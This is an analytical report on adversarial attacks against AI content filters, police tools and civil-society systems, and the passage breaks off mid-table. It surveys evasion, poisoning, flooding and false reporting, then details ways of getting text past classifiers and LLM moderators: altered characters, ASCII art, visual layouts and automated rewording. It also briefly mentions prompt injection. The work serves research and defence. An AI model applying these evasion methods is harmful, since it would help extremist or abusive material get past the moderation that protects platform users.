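# Attacks on AI Content Filters, Police Tools and Civil-Society Systems

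## How automated moderation works and where it can be attacked

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images, recordings and videos an online service will carry. The large platforms leave most of it to content filters, automated systems that allow an item, block it or send it to a person. Police forces and civil-society groups also have more material than their staff could read, so they use related software. Wherever such a system makes decisions, someone stands to gain from a wrong one. A seller of fake medicine wants a banned advertisement to pass, and a political operative may want an opponent's lawful video removed. In a 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, Marcus Comiter called the manipulation of such systems an "AI attack". The computer scientist Christo Wilson pointed out in Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019)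 that research on the subject is called "adversarial learning".

TikTok now automates most of its video removals. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, and the company removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%. Automated systems accounted for 97.4% of those removals, according to TikTok figures reported in allAfrica's *Kenya*. The share was about 87% in the last quarter of 2025, based on totals published by IT-Online, and rose to nearly 97% the next quarter. That ten-point jump may reflect a change in how TikTok counts removals as well as in its systems. A fall in staffing is also consistent with more automation. TikTok had 6,354 human moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest disclosure, according to Social Media Today.

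The share of removals made by automation varies widely by type of violation. In Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, automation accounts for 19.3 million of 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts, about 81%. Nearly half of these removals were spam, where the automated share was over 99%. Without spam, the share was about 66%. It was 15% for bullying and harassment and 11% for violence and incitement.

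The platforms report these figures themselves, and their reporting is inconsistent. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what eight platforms declared in their EU transparency reports with the 630 million individual decisions they filed in a public EU database. Facebook and Instagram declared extensive automated moderation in their reports but labelled none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as non-automated, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. The headline percentages are enough to show that machines make most removal decisions on several of the largest platforms, but they are a poor basis for ranking platforms.

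### One post, from upload to retraining

TikTok runs automated checks on each uploaded video before anyone else can see it, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. The checks cover the video's images, title, description, keywords and audio, all of which the uploader controls. A determined uploader can also post from multiple accounts, so platforms police accounts as well as content. Meta limits how quickly an account can repeat actions, and TikTok says it blocked the creation of more than 352 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026, a figure reported in 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*.

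One check compares the video with files already identified as prohibited. For child abuse imagery, TikTok uses lists of digital fingerprints from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Some of the tools behind these lists compute a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for files that look similar. An adversary controls the file he uploads, so he can try to alter it until its hash no longer matches, or to build a harmless-looking file whose hash does match, which is known as a collision.

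Matching finds only material that somebody has already identified. New material goes to moderation classifiers, which are models trained to score how likely an item is to break a rule. TikTok uses separate classifiers for pictures, sound and text, and has started to add large language models, which can read an item alongside a written policy and judge whether it complies. Unlike the classifiers, these language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model treats text inside the item as an instruction. Uploaders try to get past moderation models with evasion attacks, in which they change an item so that the system misjudges it but people still understand it. A successful attack produces a false negative, which is a prohibited item that the system lets through.

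The platform sets a threshold score above which the system acts. TikTok in effect has two thresholds. Its system automatically removes videos that score above the higher one, and TikTok reserves automatic removal for clear-cut cases such as nudity. Videos that score between the two go to a human moderator. Meta's classifiers can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. An outsider cannot change these thresholds but can learn something about where they lie by watching what gets through.

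Human reviewers see the video in its context and catch much that the classifier cannot. Their time is scarce, so Meta uses software to order their queue by severity, how fast an item is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. An adversary can control the volume of submissions, sending so many items or reports that reviewers fall behind or hurry. This attack, called flooding, can work even if the classifier makes no unusual mistakes.

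If the video passes, it goes public and other users can report it. TikTok also reviews videos again if they get many views. Reporting opens the system to false accusation, in which people report a permitted item or account to get it removed. EU users sent Facebook about 654,000 legal notices in the first half of 2025, and only about 19% led Meta to remove or restrict anything. Most of the rest were presumably sincere, which makes malicious notices hard to pick out. Meta says people handle all of these notices, but for duplicates it applies the original decision again. This saves labour and keeps decisions consistent, but it also repeats any mistake in the first decision.

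A user who loses a video can appeal to TikTok's moderators. Users in the EU can also turn to outside bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about six services, including complaints that a platform left violating content up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Appeals matter because moderation systems produce many false positives, which are permitted items flagged as violations. TikTok reinstated about 6.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, equal to 3.3% of the quarter's removals. People whose content was correctly removed can also appeal in the hope that a second reviewer will be careless.

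The last step feeds back into the earlier ones. TikTok uses its moderators' decisions to improve the underlying models, so a decision about one video may become a training example for the classifier that scores later ones. A poisoning attack corrupts the data, labels or reports from which a system learns. Outsiders rarely have direct access to training data, but they can submit posts, reports and appeals, and false ones that survive review may end up as labels.

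### Why a model misreads what a person reads correctly

People label a large set of examples as violating or acceptable, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as often as possible. The classifier learns patterns that usually accompany violations in those examples, such as words that tend to occur together, a large area of bare skin in a frame, or music that a banned group often uses. Nothing in training requires it to learn the rule itself. These patterns mostly agree with the rule on everyday material, so the classifier can do very well in testing.

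A classifier that relies on the words that usually accompany abuse can make two kinds of mistake. It may flag a woman who quotes an insult in order to complain about it, and it may pass a threat made in terms that only its target would recognise. A person who knows the situation gets both right. In its filing, TikTok acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that some words can be hateful in one context and break no rule in another.

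Evasion exploits this gap by changing the patterns a classifier scores while keeping the meaning. A sender can lower the score by removing a telltale pattern or adding patterns typical of harmless posts. A small change can be enough if the item scored just above the threshold. The human recipient reads for meaning and can still understand the message. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes deployed moderators as imperfect filters whose operators have to balance safety against usability and cost. If so, attackers will always have some gap to look for, and the practical questions are how wide it is and how hard it is to find.

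### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can use the learned parameters to calculate which changes to an item would lower its score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only outputs. Yang and colleagues assume a black-box attacker with an ordinary account, who has no access to the architecture, parameters, training data or moderation logic and can observe only whether an item passed and, on some services, a confidence score. This describes most people who try to get something past a social media platform. The distinction blurs when a platform builds on a model that anyone can download, because the attacker can then study the internals of a closely related model. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and a defence tested only against attacks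 that predate it has not been seriously tested.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = (items flagged before manipulation and passed after it) ÷ (items flagged before manipulation)

If a filter flags 800 of 1,000 prohibited posts, and manipulation then gets 600 of those 800 past it, the attack success rate is 600 ÷ 800, or 75%. This calculation excludes the 200 posts that the filter missed from the start, since they needed no attack to get through. If those posts still pass, 800 of the 1,000 now reach the public, so the success rate alone understates how much prohibited material gets past a weak filter.

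A high success rate can also overstate how effective an attack is. If the manipulation makes a post unreadable, the attacker gains nothing by getting it past the filter, and researchers will miss this unless they have people read the altered posts. The number of attempts matters too. A 75% success rate on the first attempt shows a much stronger attack than 75% after a thousand queries, which a real platform might notice. Most tests also measure a classifier by itself, while on a platform the same post would still face account checks, user reports and possibly a second review if it became popular.

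### Base rates, and why the threshold cannot simply come down

Platforms can counter evasion by lowering the threshold, so that a disguised item still scores high enough to trigger action. But almost everything people post is harmless, so a lower threshold can also flag many harmless posts.

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts in a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

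- Harmful posts: 10,000, of which the filter flags 9,500 and misses 500.
- Harmless posts: 9,990,000, of which the filter flags 99,900.
- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 99,900), or about 8.7%.

The filter wrongly flags more than ten posts for each one it flags correctly, and automatic removal would take them all down. If people reviewed every flagged post instead, at a minute each, that one day's flags would take about 1,820 hours.

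Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the filter then catches 99% of harmful posts and flags 3% of harmless ones. It finds 400 more harmful posts and flags 199,800 more harmless ones, roughly 500 for each extra catch, and precision falls to about 3.2%. The extra false positives make it easier for an attacker to flood the review queue.

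The assumption of 1 in 1,000 is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21%. Meta calls this measure prevalence and defines it as the percentage of times that people see violating content. Because it counts views of what remained after enforcement, the share of violating posts among all uploads could well differ, but the figures are an adequate guide to the order of magnitude.

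Real platforms' removals are far more accurate than those of the imaginary one. Meta put its precision on Facebook at about 91% at the end of the first half of 2026, and TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were correct, as Social Media Today reported. To reach 91% in the example while still catching 9,500 harmful posts, the filter could make only about 940 false flags, or one for every 10,600 harmless posts. TikTok's volume also implies a low false-flag rate. A 1% error rate on 42.2 billion videos would produce some 420 million wrong flags in a quarter, more than twice the number of videos the company removed for any reason.

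A filter can reach such precision by acting automatically only on very high scores and letting many violations through. Facebook appears to have made that choice. In the figures it declared to the EU, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, its precision is 96% and its recall, the share of violating items that the system catches, is 52%. Facebook also declared an accuracy of 100%, but accuracy counts every correct decision, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone, so a filter that did nothing would be 99.9% accurate in the example above. YouTube's figures for user content show that accuracy can be high even when recall is very low, since it declared an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. A recall that low probably has more to do with how YouTube filled in the form than with how its filters perform.

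The choice of denominator can also make moderation look more accurate than it is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, while its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) found that about one removal in ten was an error. These figures are compatible because nearly all content is harmless and stays up, so even a large number of wrongful removals is a tiny fraction of the total.

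Meta has also scaled back its moderation by ending proactive enforcement of all but its most serious policies, such as those on terrorism and child exploitation. Removals fell steeply. In one reporting period in 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, the lowest number since 2018. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that both had increased. Meta presented the accompanying drop in mistaken removals as a success, but Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20%.

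## Why these institutions attract adversaries

In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, written for policymakers, Comiter (2019) expected attacks on AI to affect five areas soonest: content filters, the military, law enforcement, human tasks handed over to AI, and civil society. Under civil society, he mostly discussed people evading surveillance by their own governments, and he thought this evasion could be good. He did not argue that anyone would attack systems run by civil-society groups, so applying his reasoning to those systems goes beyond what he claimed.

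### Comiter's premises

Platforms relied on content filters because people were sharing more than three billion images a day, far more than any staff could look at. In the first quarter of 2018 Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content, 96% of which algorithms had flagged. Comiter thought police forces had a similar problem, with huge amounts of video and few people to watch it. An organisation this dependent on a system has to keep using it even after learning that people can fool it.

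Comiter also expected attacks on filters to go unnoticed. A company will usually notice that its servers have crashed, but a prohibited video that gets past a filter looks like any other permitted upload. The platform can still learn about the video from users who report it or outside researchers who find it. Attacks on police tools may be even harder to notice. If a face search misses a suspect, the officer sees the same result as if the suspect had never been in the database.

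The Belfer Center report is less convincing on the damage such an attack could do. Comiter wrote that an attack on an extremist-content filter would at worst make it ineffective, which is no worse than having no filter. But a platform that trusts its filter probably employs fewer reviewers than it would without one. An attacker may also want the filter to remove someone else's lawful posts, which a platform with no filter would have left up.

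Two of the premises are specific to the police. Most forces are too small to build an AI system or even to specify one properly, so they buy finished products from various private companies, and no single force spends enough to insist on strong security. Many local forces also protect their own computers poorly, and an attacker who steals the data behind a model can build a copy and practise on it. A joint purchasing standard might improve the products, but it would not secure the forces' own computers. Comiter cited a laboratory demonstration in which patterned glasses degraded face recognition, but he described no actual attack on a police force.

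The last premise, about shared models, comes from Comiter's discussion of commercial AI, although he gives filters for illicit content as an example. If many companies rent one supplier's model, an attack that works on one company should work on them all. Comiter called this a "monoculture". Companies that build their own models avoid this problem, but each has to pay for its own defences, and a specialist supplier may be able to afford better ones. Sharing a model could therefore make successful attacks rarer but more damaging.

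This explains why the systems would be easy to attack and hard to defend, but it explains much less about why anyone would want to attack them.

### What makes a target worth attacking

An attacker has to expect a gain that outweighs the effort, expense and risk. The gain depends on what one wrong decision is worth to him. The effort, expense and risk depend on whether he can submit material at all, whether he can see what the system decided, how easily he can try again, and how likely he is to be punished. The table compares the three kinds of institution on these points. The ratings are rough judgements, and "high" always means more attractive to an attacker.

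| | Content filters | Police tools | Civil-society systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from one wrong decision | Low for a spam post, high for a video that spreads | High, since a suspect may avoid arrest | Varies; high if one false item can discredit an investigation |
| Open access | High; anyone with an account can submit | Low; police choose what to analyse | High if the public can send in material, otherwise low |
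| Visible feedback | High; the uploader can usually see whether a post stays up | Low; a suspect may never learn of a search | Low; a sender may never learn how the group judged an item |
| Cheap retries | High | Low | Medium; repeated submissions may arouse suspicion |
| Safety from punishment | High for spam, lower for terrorist or child abuse material | Low | High for an attacker abroad or one working for a state |

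Content filters rate high on almost every measure, except that a single post is often worth little. Spammers make up for that by posting in bulk, so they can fail most of the time and still succeed. Comiter lists police tools alongside content filters, but people attacking police tools have more to gain from a single success and few chances to achieve it. Someone hiding from a face search may have one chance and no way to check beforehand that his disguise works.

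The available survey evidence on access is not specific to these institutions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could do with their models. About 35% described conditions that would allow a black-box evasion attack, and only 4% described conditions that would allow a white-box one.

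Access also tended to be either tightly restricted or unlimited. Some 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of respondents reported a limit in that range, so researchers had concentrated on a situation that is uncommon in practice. A public platform probably allows nearly unlimited queries, though it can restrict or close accounts that send too many.

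### How retries change the odds

Cheap retries can turn a weak attack into a strong one. Suppose that 1% of altered versions of a prohibited item get past a filter, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300. If the platform improves its filter so that only 0.1% of versions pass, the chance of success in 100 attempts falls to about 9.5%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. The attacker therefore needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which adds very little work unless he types each post himself.

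Real attempts are rarely independent. Versions of one video share most of their content, so if the filter detects something that none of the edits changed, it will block them all. In the extreme case, 1% of items pass in every version and the other 99% never pass. The average pass rate is still 1%, but an attacker with one video has a 1% chance of success however many versions he tries. Platforms can also respond to failed attempts by suspending the account or adding the blocked file to a list of known material, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

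Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If he can see which versions passed, he can build on the ones that came closest, and his chances rise with each attempt. Once a version has passed, he can post copies of it until somebody notices. The 63% figure is best treated as a reason not to judge a filter by a single attempt.

### Did extremist groups attack the filters?

Comiter made one forecast that can now be checked. The Islamic State (IS, also called ISIS) had recruited successfully through social media, and he expected future groups to copy it. He thought these groups, faced with better filters, were "likely to be the first adopters of AI attacks against these filters". He also expected the attacks to become easy. Software for producing them already existed, and he thought turning it into a one-click tool would be "a weekend project". The user would supply an image and get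 back a version that looked the same to people but passed the filter.

Whether the forecast came true depends partly on what counts as an AI attack. Comiter defined it as any purposeful manipulation of an AI system meant to make it malfunction. Blurring a logo qualifies under that definition, but extremists were not the first to use such methods, since spammers and fraudsters had been disguising their material for years. The more interesting claim is that extremists would use software to calculate changes that people cannot see. Published research on IS supporters describes a great deal of evasion but no confirmed case of this.

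The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, studied an early case on Facebook. In *The Propaganda Pipeline*, Ayad (2020) followed a network of IS supporters for 87 days and found 288 accounts, 90 of them run by one user. Supporters blurred the group's symbols, placed news broadcasters' logos over its videos and broke up words in their posts. These light edits seemed to be enough to get past Facebook's matching of known terrorist files. One video that included beheadings stayed up for more than two weeks and drew over 16,300 views. Ayad thought it probably stayed up because the user's description called the group terrorists.

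The network also survived by replacing accounts. It kept some in reserve, and when Facebook closed one, its owner directed followers to another. "They delete one account, and I replace it with 10 others," one user boasted, according to the BBC's *ISIS 'still evading detection on Facebook', report says*. Facebook said that its normal counter-terrorism processes had removed 250 of the 288 accounts, so the supporters carried on despite losing most of their accounts, applying the retry calculation to accounts as well as posts.

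Their methods changed little over the next few years. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), a research network, reported overlays of emojis, watermarks and harmless pictures, as well as images that repeated a banned symbol many times, and described these methods as recent or increasingly common (GNET, 2022). A news logo causes particular difficulty because a filter then has to tell propaganda from reporting about it. GNET (2023) found that efforts to evade moderation "have not seemed to change much". Another GNET article describes pro-IS outlets that gave followers the key to a code of 42 emojis, so that they could read words a keyword filter would miss. It calls the outlets' techniques for producing content low-cost.

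ISD's *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026) covers hundreds of accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, and includes an IS video on TikTok with more than 249,000 views. It is a snapshot and does not estimate the networks' total size. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) reports that Ayad, who wrote the ISD study, found 350 IS accounts on Facebook. Supporters were still blurring the group's branding and using coded language. They had also adopted AI, but to make propaganda, including videos in which the group's dead leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi gives speeches. People who can make such videos could presumably learn to use a filter-evasion tool if they needed one and it were available.

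Many pro-IS accounts may not need a way to evade content filters. In *Forgetting the basics?*, McCafferty (2026) identified 158 such accounts on Facebook in January 2026 that posted official, branded material with little attempt to disguise it. Together they had about 376,000 followers, although some people probably followed several accounts. All 158 were still active in March. McCafferty blames the large American platforms' retreat from proactive moderation and argues that existing matching tools should catch much of this material.

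That complicates the test, because Comiter's forecast was conditional on better filters, and that condition was met only for a time. From 2016 the large platforms made a sustained effort to remove IS material, and the group's supporters moved to Telegram and then to many smaller services. They continue to move, and *No shadowbans. No algorithmic games* (Ristuccia, 2026) documents pro-IS exploitation of the platform UpScrolled. When moderation was strict, supporters edited their files by hand, replaced their accounts or left. After it loosened, some no longer even edited their files.

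A calculated attack leaves a video looking unchanged, so a researcher who finds an official IS video on Facebook cannot tell by eye whether someone has altered its pixels. Some of the accounts that seemed to make no effort to evade the filter could in principle have used such an attack. Weak enforcement is a much simpler explanation for why their videos stayed up, however, and supporters with a reliable tool for these attacks would have little reason to keep blurring logos.

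The evidence is also nearly all about IS, while Comiter was writing about malicious organisations in general. *Guns, Incels, and Algorithms* (Gabrielle Armstrong-Scott and James Waldo, Belfer Center, 2023) describes widespread material from white supremacists and "incels", men who define themselves by involuntary celibacy. Platforms had concentrated on listed Islamist groups and overlooked much of the rest, so these other extremists may have had less to evade. For IS, at least, the forecast looks wrong about method, though it was right that the group's supporters would keep trying to get past filters.

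### How real attackers choose their methods

The IS record fits a broader objection to research on AI attacks. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which measure how much each small change to an item would raise or lower the model's score. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack deployed systems use much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against academic attacks.

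Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords and other information. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain scores to some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers looked at a small subset of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades. The sample excludes any page that evaded the detector completely, because such a page would have received a confident score.

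Facebook's spam filter gives attackers another reason to keep their attacks simple. It has four layers, and the upper ones, which combine machine learning with ordinary rules, are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated probing. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so attackers get little information for improving their next attempt. The "high" rating for feedback in the table therefore probably overstates how much feedback spammers get.

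A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector showed how much of the effort in an attack is human time. Organisers ranked entrants by how few queries they needed. The winning team used 320 but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, yet researchers usually count queries, not working hours. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money.

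Comiter compared his "weekend project" to deepfakes, which amateurs began making in large numbers once someone had put the technique into an easy-to-use app. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, disagreed, in a remark quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He said that the calculation is easy and that the hard part is building a tool whose attacks are varied and share no obvious pattern. Defenders could easily block attacks that all had the same pattern. The lack of documented use among IS supporters is consistent with Berlin's view, although it could also mean that they never wanted such a tool.

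Surveys of practitioners don't settle the objection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning do happen, but that ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets seemed to be a larger concern. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier study based on interviews with 28 organisations, concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. If few organisations can recognise an attack, a shortage of reported cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

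Newer evidence is thin. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect network intrusions, repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It takes this claim from Apruzzese's earlier work and endorses it without a new search for evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues addressed whether real attackers compute gradients in their conference slides, where they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)".

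Even if the objection is right about method, it does not make the filters safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the best ones instead of calculating which changes to make, and assumes that his strategy would otherwise be much the same. He would still be searching for the same weakness, which is that the model scores surface patterns. A person who blurs a logo exploits that weakness without searching for it. The drawback of simple edits for the attacker is that people can see them. A reviewer who looks at a blurred IS video will probably recognise it, but would not notice a well-calculated change to its pixels.

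Gradients mainly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs, so they are most useful when attempts are hard to repeat. An attacker on a social media platform can easily try again and has little reason to learn the mathematics. Someone trying to defeat a police tool may get only one try, and would gain more from calculating an attack in advance on a copy of the model. The evidence that real attackers use simple methods comes mostly from spam, phishing and propaganda, and it may be a poor guide to how a well-funded criminal would try to defeat face recognition.

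## Evading text classifiers

Most real attackers edit content by hand, and text is the easiest kind to edit. An edit's effect depends on how the filter converts text into numbers.

### From words to a score

A text classifier splits a post into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words or single characters. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and combines these lists into a score.

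If a cookery forum banned any mention of pineapple, its classifier would probably have a single token for "pineapple" and have been trained on thousands of banned posts containing it. The misspelling "p1neapple" would not be in its vocabulary, so the software would split it into fragments, perhaps "p", "1", "ne" and "apple". People could read the misspelling almost as fast as the original, but the classifier would receive four tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data, one of which appeared mostly in harmless posts about fruit.

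A much simplified classifier shows what this does to the score. Suppose each token adds to or subtracts from a total, *z*, which the classifier converts into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

If the total starts at −2 and "pineapple" adds 3, then *z* is 1 and the score is 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. The misspelling removes the 3, which lowers the score to 0.12. The member could instead keep the word and add four friendly words that each subtract 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.27. In a modern model, each token's effect depends on the tokens around it, so the calculation is far more complicated, but both methods can still work.

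Researchers have often tested these ideas on Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw that scores comments for "toxicity". Its developers collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them, according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini et al., 2017). *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means about seven readers in ten would find the comment toxic. The score therefore gives little indication of how severe the toxicity is.

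A toxicity score can also change for reasons that would not make a message seem more or less toxic to a reader. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018), an apology posted on Twitter scored 0.77, apparently because it contained the word "suck". Adding an exclamation mark raised the score to 0.79, and repeating the apology raised it to 0.82.

### Altered characters

Swapping, adding or removing characters breaks up the tokens that a classifier has learned to associate with violations, but people can still read the text easily. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues took phrases from Perspective's website and found that small misspellings and stray punctuation could sharply lower the phrases' toxicity scores. Gröndahl and colleagues showed in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) that typos, altered word boundaries and added harmless words worked against a range of hate-speech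 detectors.

Both results come from an earlier generation of systems. Yang and colleagues, whose main experiment concerns layout, also tested three older automated attacks, which change characters or single words, against thirteen current moderation systems. About a third of the altered sentences got past Perspective, at most 10% past OpenAI's GPT-4o, and no more than 8% past Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures overstate the attacks' effect because they include harmful sentences that would have passed unaltered. Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the unaltered sentences, depending on the type of harm, so the attacks may have added very little.

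Some language models are still vulnerable to simple character swaps. In *Read Over the Lines*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024) tested one such swap on ten models. It worked 28% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview and every time on three models that anyone can download. A small platform that runs a free model on its own servers could still have the problem Perspective had in 2017.

The usual defence is text normalisation. Before the classifier scores a post, software replaces lookalike characters with ordinary letters, deletes invisible ones and rejoins words that someone has broken apart. On the cookery forum, this would turn "p1neapple" back into "pineapple", which the classifier would score as usual. Normalisation takes little computing power and needs no retraining, but it has to leave ordinary text intact. Several Cyrillic letters look exactly like Latin ones, for example, so a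 rule that converted them all would garble every post in Russian. Similarly, a rule that changed every "1" to an "i" would corrupt numbers, which is what most 1s are part of.

At the same time, Perspective's developers had to fix the early model's habit of giving high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender, which arose because most training comments containing those terms were abusive. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that the service had improved greatly within three years. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested it after a further update and still found serious weaknesses in several categories of toxic language.

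### Visual layout

Layout attacks exploit the difference between how people see text on a screen and how classifiers process it. If the lines of a birthday poem begin with the letters of a friend's name, the friend can see the name by looking down the margin. A classifier processes the poem as a single sequence of tokens, in which those letters are far apart. Similarly, a layout attack may contain all the prohibited words but connect them through an arrangement visible only on a screen.

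An extreme way to evade text classifiers is to write in ASCII art, in which typed characters form large letters or pictures. Berezin and colleagues wrote 26 toxic phrases in 269 styles of ASCII lettering, and none of the ten language models they tested could read them. The models often gave "hello world" as the message. Three dedicated tools, including Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, also failed. The researchers chose styles they considered readable but did not test them on other readers.

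Retraining reduced the attack success rate against the larger of two models from 100% to 18%, but the model handled new styles much better than new phrases. Two specially designed kinds of lettering still evaded it 96% of the time. A platform can instead detect any ASCII art and send it to a reviewer, though this also delays harmless pictures. GPT-4o detected the ordinary kind every time but missed most or all of the specially designed kinds.

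Yang and colleagues tested subtler layouts and measured whether people could read them. They mixed 249 harmful sentences of at most ten words into enthusiastic reviews of hotels, restaurants, films, music and products, using spacing, position and emphasis to draw the reader's eye to the harmful words. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of posts, which narrowed 108 possible layouts to 21. In the second round, 250 people looked at posts on their phones, said whether they saw anything harmful and typed out what they had seen. The researchers kept the ten layouts in which at least 80% of people recognised the harmful text. The attack then tried up to three of these on each detector and stopped as soon as one got through.

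A single attempt reduced detection from 45–100%, depending on the system and type of harm, to 0–17%. Microsoft's Azure service and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were the most resistant. Yang and colleagues report that after three attempts, the thirteen systems detected less than 1% of the harmful content, while over 86% of people could recognise it.

That headline is slightly stronger than the detailed results, in which evasion reached "up to" 100%. The number of systems also varies. It is ten in the conclusion, which matches the number covered by the single-attempt results. Four older classifiers, tested separately, still caught between 12% and 16% of the posts after three attempts. They had caught only 60% to 69% of the plain sentences, so they were worse than most of the newer systems at catching plain sentences but better at resisting evasion.

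The recognition figure may be too high for casual readers, because participants knew that the study was about harmful language and every question asked them to look for some. Someone scrolling past a hotel review may never notice it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their rates apply to informed, attentive readers. Participants flagged only about 3% of entirely harmless posts, so the warning did not make them see harm everywhere. They also had to type what they saw, which let the researchers correct for false claims of recognition. This correction lowered the average across the 21 layouts from 83% to 80%.

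For the three-attempt test, the researchers applied recognition rates from the user study to newly generated posts. They cautiously used the rate for the least readable layout involved, 86%, but this is still an estimate because participants had not read those posts. The detectors also failed on sentences of up to twenty words, while the round that measured recognition used sentences of at most ten.

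Nobody tested the posts on a live platform, where readers could report them and reviewers would notice the odd formatting. The attack is therefore most useful for a message that has to reach a few people quickly, and less useful for one that has to stay online.

Normalisation works less well against these visual tricks than against misspellings. A platform can strip out colour and highlighting, but Yang and colleagues found that about 80% of people still recognised the content in a layout that relied on capital letters alone. Lowering the threshold reduced accuracy too much to be practical. They also found that telling a language model to watch for such tricks did not generalise well. They recommend building the relevant transformations into the model itself, which only its developer can do. They did not warn the six suppliers before submitting the paper because they believed no supplier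 could fix the problem alone.

A more direct defence is to render the post as it will appear on a screen and run software that reads text in images. This recovers the information lost when the text is split into tokens. However, it takes more computation than reading text directly, and the same post can look different on a phone and a laptop. Berezin and colleagues got inconsistent results when they tried two text-reading tools on ASCII lettering. They warn that a platform has to check both the large letters and the small text that forms them, since either could contain abuse.

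### Rewording

Rewording a post can remove the words a classifier was trained to count as evidence while keeping the meaning. For example, "the soup was cold" can become "the soup had lost its heat". The reworded post contains no odd characters or formatting for a platform to clean up. Until recently, software that searched for effective rewordings mostly replaced one word at a time, which sometimes took several thousand attempts.

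Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, studied attackers limited to 50 attempts per text. They chose this limit because platforms reportedly let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. Their method, TREPAT, uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text. One version submits the rephrased passages directly, while the other breaks each rephrasing into small edits and combines the ones that lower the classifier's confidence most.

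The researchers trained classifiers for four tasks related to misinformation. The table shows how often each attack, within 50 attempts, changed the decision of one of these classifiers, which was built on BERT, a widely used language model. The word-replacement attack is BERT-ATTACK, an older method.

| Type of text | Average length | Word replacement | TREPAT, direct | TREPAT, small edits |
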